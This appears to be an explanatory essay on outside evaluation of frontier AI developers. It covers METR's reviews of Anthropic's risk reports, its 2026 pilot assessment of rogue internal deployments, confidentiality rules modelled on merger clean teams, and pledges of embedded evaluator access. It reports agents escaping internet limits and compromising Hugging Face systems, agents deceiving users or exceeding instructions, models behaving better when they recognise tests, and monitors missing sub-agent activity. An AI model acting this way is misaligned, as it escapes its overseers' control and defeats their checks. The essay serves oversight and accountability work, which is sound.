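METR removed the significant objection from its updated automated-R&D review because it expected Anthropic to correct the mistake in the survey results that had prompted it. Anthropic had disclosed in correspondence that one of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question again. METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. An accurate report would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

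METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-up conversations for the next review. Even a sceptical reviewer may repeat a developer's error if she has only the developer's summary.

METR's overall verdict was the same in both versions of each 2026 review. Anthropic could correct a miscount or explain an unclear argument within days or weeks, but a better survey or a harder set of tests would have required new research. METR therefore mostly influenced the accuracy and clarity of the reports, although its questions about the chain of thought also affected how Anthropic trains its models. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and the internal review of the pilot report, but did not endorse every concern in them.

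METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the Opus 4.6 report as METR first received it, and gives the same advice about the automated-R&D review. This is sensible, because someone who reads only an updated review will think the developer's first attempt was better than it was. The updated reviews also describe changes METR expected to see in the public reports, rather than changes Anthropic had already published. For the pilot report, readers can see that the number of objections fell but cannot compare the two lists of objections.

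### A critique of the developer's case

When announcing the pilot review, METR distinguished it from a "holistic" assessment, in which an outside evaluator builds their own case for how risky or safe a model is. In the pilot, Anthropic presented its own evidence and arguments, and METR critiqued them. METR added that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

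A reviewer who relies on a company's evidence can be more certain of her criticisms than of her agreement. METR could show, without trusting Anthropic, that answers of "less than 50%" cannot establish a very low risk, because the weakness was in Anthropic's own survey. When METR agreed with a claim, it relied on evidence that Anthropic had selected and, for effective compute, on figures it could not verify.

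The developer also chooses which dangers to discuss. In its pilot report, Anthropic examined nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe. One was that a model might leak the company's secrets to harm it. Anthropic said this was the route it was least able to rule out, though also the one furthest from direct catastrophe. The report on Opus 4.6 covers only the other eight routes. METR agreed that a low risk on all eight meant a low risk overall, and did not discuss the missing route.

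METR did notice another omission in the Opus 4.6 report. The pilot report had listed the assumptions its conclusion depended on, including that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. The Opus 4.6 report left that assumption off its list, which METR classed as a significant problem. Such omissions are harder to find in a developer's first risk report, because reviewers have no earlier report to compare it with.

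Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. Under a non-disclosure agreement, the company checked each review for confidential information before publication. It made no changes to the pilot review or the automated-R&D review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model, and said the rewording did not affect any major conclusion.

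Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not do so, even though METR found that the automated-R&D section failed to support its conclusion. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if a review had never been published. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove confidential details but not block a whole review.

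Someone also has to request a review. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

In a full independent assessment, the evaluator would choose the questions and gather much of the evidence herself, as METR set out to do in its 2026 pilot with four developers. For the staff survey, she would choose participants from a list of everyone who had used the model heavily, let them answer with any percentage, and read the replies before the company contacted anyone about them.

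## METR's 2026 assessment of four developers at once

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot in which it built its own case about four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, critiqued one developer's evidence and arguments. The pilot assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the pilot.

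METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust enough to survive a determined effort to stop them. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

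### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

METR had planned the project the previous autumn. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

Most outside evaluations cover a single model around the time of its release. That timing works for dangers that begin with release, such as a customer asking for help with a weapon, but not as well for rogue deployments. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and may use some models it never releases. An assessment of the company can cover whatever models its staff are using at the time. It also isn't tied to a launch date, whereas METR finished its review of Claude Opus 4.6 weeks after the model went on sale.

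Combining four companies in one report may also make a company willing to publish an embarrassing fact, if readers cannot tell which of the four it concerns.

### From agreement to publication

The pilot had six steps.

1. METR negotiated an agreement with each company.
2. It requested non-public information about what the company's best models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company's AI was improving.
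3. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.
6. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve or block.

METR produced much of the evidence in the pilot itself, whereas Anthropic had chosen most of the evidence in the reviews of its risk reports. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from breaking into METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. They also collected incidents in which agents had deceived their users or exceeded their instructions, drawing on public documents, METR's own tests, and private disclosures by the companies. One METR researcher had worked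 inside Anthropic for several weeks to test its monitoring, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately.

METR still had to take some answers on trust. It argued in part that monitors could usefully read the models' reasoning, and it based this partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. Any of the four companies could have been sincere but mistaken. In METR's first review of Anthropic, the company sincerely gave a wrong answer to a similar question and corrected it only after METR asked for details.

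METR also held confidential information from four competing developers at the same time. METR (2026) described its precautions in a post on 17 February, the day after the assessment window opened. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its outputs, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

### The redaction summary statement

In a "redaction summary statement" near the top of the report, METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted information that was "important to our conclusions".

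This statement is useful because METR had seen the missing parts and could tell readers whether they mattered. But it could be true even if there were many redactions, as long as METR thought none was important. It also covers all four companies together, so a reader can't tell whether one company removed a hundred details and another none.

METR calls a statement "qualified" if it discloses important gaps. A qualified statement would have warned readers that they could not fully check the conclusions against the published evidence. The hidden evidence would not necessarily have been alarming, since a company might equally withhold a technical detail that made METR less worried.

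METR has since published a qualified statement about one of the four companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know METR's overall conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but can't judge for themselves which interpretation is right.

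A statement about redactions can also be stronger than the one in the pilot report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions to the review, although it had the right to make them and to veto publication. This is stronger than saying there were no important redactions, which requires a judgement about what is important.

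In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that relying on that judgement is a weak point. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants evaluators to publish enough evidence that outsiders need not trust their scientific judgement as well, because methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are immature and competent researchers could disagree about which facts are important. Publishing the evidence would also help people distinguish a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the companies. Readers can learn from a redaction summary statement how much the evaluator thinks is missing, but they cannot use it to assess the evaluator.

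### What a silent exit hides

METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and listed the reasons in a footnote. The first was that any company could silently leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved the first piece of its non-public information for the public report.

Companies received their private reports before they had to give this approval. A company that disliked METR's findings about it could therefore have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. Withdrawing would have kept the company's own results out of the public report, but no company could veto the report itself.

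The published report's list of participants shows that four companies stayed in the pilot to the end, but not how many began it. The report would look the same if METR had approached only four, if a fifth had refused at the start, or if a fifth had left in April because its staff were too busy.

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies go through such a process and 30 of them receive a worrying private report. Half of those 30 leave, and 7 of the other 70 leave for unrelated reasons. The public then sees 78 companies, of which 15 (19%) had a worrying report, compared with 30% of the original group. Anyone who treated the remaining companies as typical of the industry would think it safer than it is.

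Of the 22 companies that left, 15 (68%) had a worrying report. A visible exit would therefore be quite strong evidence of a problem, which is presumably why a company would want to leave silently. Suppose a reader notices that a developer is absent from the report, and that only one in five absent developers had joined and left. If the others were no worse than average, she should put the chance of a worrying result at about 38%, only a little above the 30% she would have assumed without looking at the list.

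The bias would be smaller if companies rarely left because of bad results. METR has not said that any company left, and possibly none did. But readers can't use a developer's absence as evidence either way.

This ambiguity is also unfair to developers that never took part. METR lists Amazon and the four participants as companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments. The mention of Amazon may well refer to a different project, and it is not evidence that Amazon joined this pilot and left. A public list of every developer that started the pilot would settle the question.

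METR could have named the participants at the start, or published only how many began and how many finished, although with so few frontier developers, people might have guessed who was missing. Either rule might have deterred a nervous company from joining. METR says it let companies withdraw silently partly to keep good working relationships with them, since they were agreeing to an untried process. If one of the four would have refused without that option, the report would have covered only three companies.

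### The other weaknesses METR listed

The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called subjective. It said that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text did not mark these removals.

Readers therefore can't assume that something didn't happen just because the report has no example of it. They also can't use the number of published incidents to estimate how common incidents were or to compare companies. If a claim in the report seems thinly supported, they can't tell whether METR had little evidence for it or had better evidence that it could not print.

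METR sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date. It told them the draft was a notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor edits in response to their comments, either to improve accuracy or to add information.

Some sentences may have changed after the companies saw them. This seems the least serious of the weaknesses, because companies can catch mistakes, such as METR's earlier error about Anthropic's staff survey. Publishing the draft beside the final version, as METR did with its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports, would let readers judge whether the edits were minor.

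METR needs companies to cooperate with its next assessment, and it acknowledged that this affected both the pilot's design and its decisions during the pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

A careful author would often leave out such claims anyway. But a regulator, a journalist or another evaluator might still have had good reason to investigate a suspicion that METR could not prove. If METR doesn't criticize a company, readers can't infer that it had no concerns about that company. They also can't tell how many of the redactions would have remained after a firm objection.

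METR has a reason for this caution because it needs access to models and records that only the companies can provide. Even an evaluator with no financial ties would have this reason to avoid offending them. The need for access matters more than the large amounts of free computing METR uses on the companies' models. Money does not explain the caution, since METR lives mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

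METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This may have made the companies more willing to disclose problems, since none had to fear that a rival would use the report in its advertising.

Readers of METR's assessment can't rank the four companies or assume that they were equally safe. METR found that the monitoring systems varied in quality, which would be true if all four companies had a mixture of good and bad monitors, or if three had good ones and the fourth did not. A regulator would want to respond differently in these two cases. A customer choosing between the companies, or an employee deciding whether to complain about her employer's safeguards, would learn little from the finding.

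Pooling also limits what the companies can learn from each other. Cotra notes that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public. An engineer who reads that another developer's monitor caught a certain kind of misconduct needs to know how the monitor worked before she can copy it. She has little need for the company's name, but removing technical details to hide that name could leave out much of what she does need.

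METR stands by its conclusions despite these weaknesses. The weaknesses seem to matter less for the main conclusion's warning that a small rogue deployment was plausible than for its reassurance that agents could not have made one robust. A few well-documented tests and incidents can show that the warning is right, even if METR missed other examples. The reassurance depends more on METR having seen the worst cases and the weakest safeguards, and it applies only to the companies that stayed in the pilot.

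### The repeat planned for late 2026

METR said in May that it tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. By early December it had not published a second report covering several companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and another from August to October 2026. The second covered only Anthropic and is the source of the qualified redaction statement. On 20 November METR also published a broad update on AI capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models rather than the companies' internal ones. METR has continued to work with OpenAI, including in OpenAI's pilot with on-site evaluators.

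The terms of the Anthropic assessment differed from those of the pilot. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. It was also harder to leave the exercise quietly, because people would have asked why if no assessment had followed Anthropic's public announcement. Three weeks before the results were published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

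METR judged that the pilot report omitted no important evidence, but the Anthropic assessment omitted most of the best evidence. This doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive. The second exercise was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is likely to involve more commercial secrets than its monitoring does. Sensitive facts about Anthropic also couldn't be hidden among those of three other companies. METR had much deeper access than in its earlier reviews, so it had more to redact.

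METR now invites developers to work with it on three questions. The first concerns a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. The second is whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much automation is speeding up the developer's progress. If several developers agreed, METR could again combine the results into a picture of the industry. The answers would need to cover the same months to be comparable, and METR would need the developers' permission to compare them.

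## Clean teams and the separation of people who know secrets

During its 2026 pilot, METR held secrets from four competing companies. Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem, because a buyer needs to examine a rival's business before buying it. They often solve this problem with a clean team, which keeps the rival's secrets away from the buyer's commercial staff.

### Why merging companies restrict what they tell each other

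A buyer needs detailed figures to decide what a company is worth. If the two compete, the buyer also learns from those figures what its rival charges and plans to do next, and the companies could use that knowledge to keep prices high. The deal might also collapse, leaving one competitor with knowledge of the other's plans. Staff of the FTC, the US competition regulator, therefore advised in 2018 that merging companies must operate independently and protect their sensitive information until the deal closes.

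The FTC has acted against such exchanges even when it did not object to the merger. For example, it charged one of two merging hair-transplant companies because their chief executives had repeatedly told each other about price floors, discounts and expansion plans.

A clean team contract sets out who can see which information. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) dates from May 2026, when the investment firm EQT was considering a bid for Intertek, a British product-testing company. Its main terms are as follows.

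- **Membership:** Members must need the information for the deal and have no role in pricing, sales, marketing, research or strategy where the two sides compete. Each side tells the other the name and job of any employee it wants to add, and silence for 12 hours counts as consent.
- **Reports to colleagues:** A member who wants to tell colleagues something based on the secrets first sends the draft to her own side's outside competition lawyers. They remove details or combine figures until the text is no longer commercially sensitive. If they can't make it safe, it stays inside the team.
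- **Return to commercial work:** If the deal fails, members may not take up competing commercial work for 12 months.
- **Destruction:** Members destroy or return the information within 10 working days of a failed deal, apart from automatic backups and records that they must keep.

Hargreaves Lansdown's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2024), from the takeover of the British investment platform, requires members to wait at least six months before returning to such work. It also keeps the team's findings from the bidders until the secrets are masked or the deal closes.

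Combining figures or delaying their release makes them less useful to a competitor. A team might report a rival's average profit margin across 50 products, or last year's margins instead of this month's. The bar on commercial work also relies on delay, since most price lists soon go out of date, even though nobody can unlearn them.

### Altice and PT Portugal

In December 2014 Altice, a multinational telecoms group, agreed to buy PT Portugal for €7.4 billion. It already owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and ONI. EU law barred Altice from taking control until the European Commission approved the deal, on 20 April 2015. The Commission's *Case M.7993* (2018) describes the companies' dealings between the agreement and the approval.

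Altice's executives met PT Portugal's managers three times in February and March 2015. They learned the company's latest revenues and margins, and its month-by-month plan for keeping business customers. They also discussed its pricing, and PT Portugal prepared slides on how it might retaliate against competitors' offers.

At Altice's request, PT Portugal also began sending weekly performance figures, including how many customers it had gained. Some Portuguese telecoms companies published such figures, but only quarterly and in combined form. Altice asked for a finer breakdown by product and received it the same day. PT Portugal sent six weekly reports, the last one five days before the Commission approved the deal.

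No clean team or confidentiality agreement covered these exchanges. PT Portugal's finance chief warned his chief executive against detailed meetings with many people while approval was pending, and Altice's head of business services told a superior that some of the emails seemed premature. Technical staff stayed away from the March meetings, but the exchanges continued. A contract like Intertek's would have required each company to tell the other promptly about any improper disclosure and help recover the information.

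Altice argued that its executive team of about ten people had been a clean team in practice, because the managers of Cabovisão and ONI had not received the information. The Commission rejected this because the executives had signed no confidentiality agreement and ran Altice's operations themselves. Altice also said that combined, anonymous figures are of limited use to a buyer trying to understand a business. The Commission accepted that a buyer may need business information to value a company, if the exchange is conducted properly, but Altice had already finished its examination of PT Portugal in November 2014.

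The Commission did not have to show that Altice had used the information. It noted that the exchange itself had harmed competition between the companies, which would be difficult to restore.

The European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in April 2018, half for acting before notifying the Commission of the deal and half for acting before approval. Besides lacking safeguards, Altice had obtained vetoes over PT Portugal's prices, contracts and senior appointments, and had intervened in its business decisions.

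Altice appealed twice and won small reductions. IEU Monitoring's *The General Court dismisses Altice Europe's action against the Commission decision* (2021) reports that the EU's General Court cut the notification fine by 10%, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing it. In 2023 the Court of Justice reduced the same fine to €52,912,500 because the Commission had not explained why two different infringements deserved identical fines, according to LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). The two fines then totaled about €115.2 million.

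Both courts treated the exchange of information as evidence that Altice had taken control too early. But National Law Review's *EU General Court Clarifies Rules Gun Jumping* notes that the General Court did not discuss the lack of a clean team, so the judgment doesn't establish that a clean team would have made the exchanges lawful. One might not have been enough, since Altice had no clear need for weekly figures after it had valued the company.

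### An evaluator with several rival clients

The idea has since spread beyond mergers. Under the EU's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies can use clean teams or independent trustees for any exchange of information, according to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (2023) explains that the guidelines also cover "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which competitors exchange information through a third party.

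An evaluator who works for several AI developers is in the hub's position. She could pass on a secret without copying any files. Suppose she has seen one developer's monitor miss everything done by sub-agents, the helper programs that an AI agent starts. If she asks the next developer whether its monitor has "the same problem", she reveals a rival's weakness. She might also suggest a training method to one developer because she has forgotten that she learned it from another.

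In a merger, a clean team is kept apart from its own company's commercial staff. An evaluator such as METR sells no competing model, so it needs to keep its projects separate from one another instead. Merging companies can drop the restrictions once they become one company, but AI developers remain rivals after an evaluation ends.

Combined figures protect AI developers less well because there are so few developers. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* reports that companies pooling data should in principle see only their own data and the final combined figures. METR did something similar in its pilot, giving each company a private report and then publishing a joint one. But suppose a joint report showed that four developers monitored 40% of their internal AI use on average. A developer that monitored 10% could work out that the other three averaged (4 ×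 40 − 10) / 3 = 50%. With two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

Clean team contracts also suggest a different way to edit an evaluator's reports. Under Intertek's contract, the lawyers who check a draft work for the side that received the secrets. Anthropic, by contrast, checked METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports itself. An evaluator's outside lawyer could check the reports instead, using criteria agreed with the developer in advance. The lawyer would have less reason than the developer to remove an embarrassing finding, but would need technical help to recognise a valuable training method.

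### METR's rules and the leaks they address

In February 2026, METR described confidentiality rules that include animal codenames, restricted access to outputs and six levels of information, from public to "internally siloed". The most restricted level includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which developer made it. Only researchers directly involved have this information.

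METR says its precautions for unreleased models help prevent accidental leaks and limit the damage if someone breaks into its systems. It doesn't give a separate reason for every rule, so some of the purposes in the table are inferences from how the rules work.

| Rule | Leak it addresses |
|---|---|
| Labels on Slack channels and documents show which of the six levels applies | A colleague shares something without realising how sensitive it is |
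| Staff use an animal codename for each unreleased model, even when both speakers know which model it is | Someone overhears a conversation or sees a stray message |
| Only researchers on an evaluation can generate or read the model's completions (its outputs) | Staff on other projects learn what a rival's model can do, or an intruder reads it through their accounts |
| Each evaluation has its own secret copy of the code | Changes to shared code reveal that METR is testing a new model, or how |
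| New staff practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews | An unexpected question from a friend or journalist draws out a secret |
| Staff log slips and near misses, and review them afterwards | The same mistake happens again |

METR warns staff about leaks that are easy to miss, such as the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and bets on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that METR *lacks* access to something. If a journalist asks about four developers in turn, and an employee says "no" to three and "no comment" to the fourth, the journalist can infer that the fourth answer is "yes". The employee therefore has to decline all four questions, even when an honest "no" would seem harmless.

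For the same reason, METR tells staff to base comments about developers on public information. Staff should generally avoid saying that no developer has anything close to a certain ability, because listeners may assume that they have seen the developers' unreleased models. One drawback is that the people who know most about a model may be unable to correct a mistaken public claim about it.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) gives an outside auditor's opinion that METR had suitably designed the security controls on its testing platform as of 1 August 2025. The auditor did not test whether the controls worked over a period of time. The opinion also provides little evidence about whether staff keep secrets in conversation, which many of the rules are meant to ensure. METR could provide better evidence by publishing a yearly summary of confidentiality lapses that leaves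 out the confidential details. A count alone would be misleading, because METR encourages staff to report lapses and a rise might only mean that they had become more candid.

METR's published rules do not mention a cool-off period between evaluations of rival developers. A researcher could therefore follow every rule in the table and still carry an idea in her head from one project to the next. A 12-month bar like Intertek's would be hard for METR to apply because it had only about 30 staff in 2025, including those in policy and operations. If 12 researchers could run evaluations and each of four developers needed three, every researcher would be tied to one developer for the year, and nobody could compare the four developers or write a joint report.

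A shorter bar that applied only to people who had seen valuable training methods would be more practical. It would matter most for evaluators who work on a developer's premises, as in OpenAI's pilot, because they can learn secrets that nobody meant to show them.

### What separation costs

Limiting who can see a model's outputs also limits who can check the conclusions drawn from them. Suppose three METR researchers read an unreleased model's transcripts and conclude that it failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability. A colleague who designed the task might notice that the model failed because an instruction was ambiguous, but she is not allowed to read the transcripts.

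The best reply is that much of the work is not secret. METR's methods, tasks and infrastructure are available more widely within the organisation, and its core team can read the standard analysis code. The colleague could find the ambiguous instruction by running the task on a public model. This wouldn't help if the three researchers had misinterpreted the transcripts. For important conclusions, METR could bring in one new reader under the same restrictions before the team finished its report. One more person would then know the secret, but that seems justified if it catches a serious error.

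Separation also makes it harder to apply lessons from one developer's mistakes to another developer's systems. An evaluator who saw one developer's monitor miss the work of sub-agents has good reason to look for the same fault at another developer, but she can't explain why she is looking.

She can avoid most of this problem by asking every developer the same general question: "In what ways can one agent start another, and how much of the resulting activity does your monitor read?" A developer with the fault would discover it while preparing the answer, without learning that a rival had it too. METR also eventually publishes much of its work on methods, so it can share a lesson from one company with the others by publishing a new test.

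The timing could still reveal the source if the question first appeared a week after a visit to one developer. The evaluator could add it with several others at the next regular revision, but waiting would be a poor choice if the fault might soon cause serious harm. Developers could agree in advance to let her warn the others immediately about such a fault without naming the company where she found it.

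Other lessons are harder to turn into a question. If one developer spends six months on a safety method that fails, a rival may waste six months on the same method, and the evaluator can't warn the rival unless the first developer agrees.

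## The 2026 pledges of employee-like access for outside evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts only two occasions before September 2026 when outside evaluators worked inside a frontier developer. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by the company's agents. During an internal test, the agents had got around limits on their internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

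Both visits were short and covered a small part of the companies' AI work. In September, both chief executives promised outside evaluators much greater access.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers should slow down the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown a large group of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

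Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators came first because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Each company would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", such as METR. They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

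Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) also reports that Altman and Amodei both offered employee-level access. Charnock and colleagues treat both statements as commitments, but describe only Amodei's as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is much weaker than a commitment.

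"Employee-like" does not specify which employee's access evaluators would get. A new sales recruit and the head of alignment research have very different access, and a company could keep its pledge while giving evaluators access close to the recruit's.

### What the White House accord added

On 29 September the White House unveiled the Accord on Super Intelligence together with an executive order. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed the voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Open Magazine's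 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

Under the accord, companies that had made no such pledge also agreed to outside scrutiny, but the accord required less of them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic describes the promise on outside scrutiny as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could meet that by hiring an auditor who reads documents in a reading room and never sees a live system.

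A company can also replace a stronger promise with a weaker one. When OpenAI announced a pilot with four evaluators in November, it said it was honouring the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from employee-level access.

### Apollo Research's argument for working inside

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues from three premises.

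One premise is that testing only the finished model can be too late. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release. By then a misaligned model could already have started a rogue deployment inside the company or tampered with its successor. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during development, before anyone could have tested the finished model.

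This is a good argument for testing earlier, but evaluators can do that without working inside the company. The four companies in METR's pilot gave METR access to internal models that the public could not use. OpenAI has also said it will open its models to outside scrutiny earlier in development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Earlier access also helps only if the evaluator understands what she sees. Apollo Research concedes elsewhere that developers know more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, and that a specialist organisation can pool those skills and use them at several developers. It says this works only if such assessments become normal across the industry.

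Apollo Research's next premise is that many risks depend on the company around the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. Anthropic's faulty setting for data vendors fits this description, since nobody testing Claude through an ordinary customer's account would have discovered it.

A developer might answer that its own staff are better placed to find such faults. The Frontier Model Forum says internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, and outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. An internal audit team would also create fewer new ways for secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators will probably see more sensitive information than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and will take up employees' time. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away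 from unrelated work, and agreeing on a cooling-off period before they can work for a competitor.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic are the best evidence against relying on internal teams. One outsider found weaknesses in the monitoring that the staff who built it had missed. This was a single trial at a company that had invited the test, so it shows that embedding an outside evaluator can work, but not how often it will.

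The remaining premise is that models can recognise tests and behave better during them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, put the rate of such awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). A released model and an experimental one are not directly comparable, so this isn't a measured trend. Stronger evidence is that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness, which means at least some of the good behaviour in tests had depended on the model knowing that it was being tested.

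However, placing evaluators in the developer's office does not stop a model from recognising a test, so evaluators who run the same artificial tests there will get the same misleading results. Some remedies do not require embedding evaluators. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that developers keep models' chains of thought readable, because much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading them. It recommends this in addition to better access for outside evaluators.

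What embedding can offer here is evidence that doesn't come from tests. Logs of real internal work show what agents did when nobody had staged anything, and training records show which behaviour earned rewards. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
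- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An evaluator could examine the second claim through a remote interface, but she would need training records, logs and monitoring systems to examine the others. Even with these, the claim that says "never" would be as hard to verify as the monitoring claim that says "all".

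The premises strongly support giving evaluators access to unfinished models, records of real use, and the staff who run the systems. They support physical presence less strongly, since a developer could provide much of this remotely. An evaluator on site can follow up a surprise faster, for example by asking the engineer responsible for an odd setting about it that afternoon. The developer can also let her use sensitive systems on its own guarded machines. "Necessary" still seems too strong a word. Apollo Research also had an interest in the conclusion, because it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

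### What evaluators asked for and what OpenAI offered

On 18 September, six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The forum is a coalition of evaluators that includes METR, so its members were partly negotiating terms for their own work. The document sets five conditions.

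1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the board without going through management.
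4. The developer does not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition defines "employee-like" access as the access given to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. The signatories want evaluators to use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as those staff.

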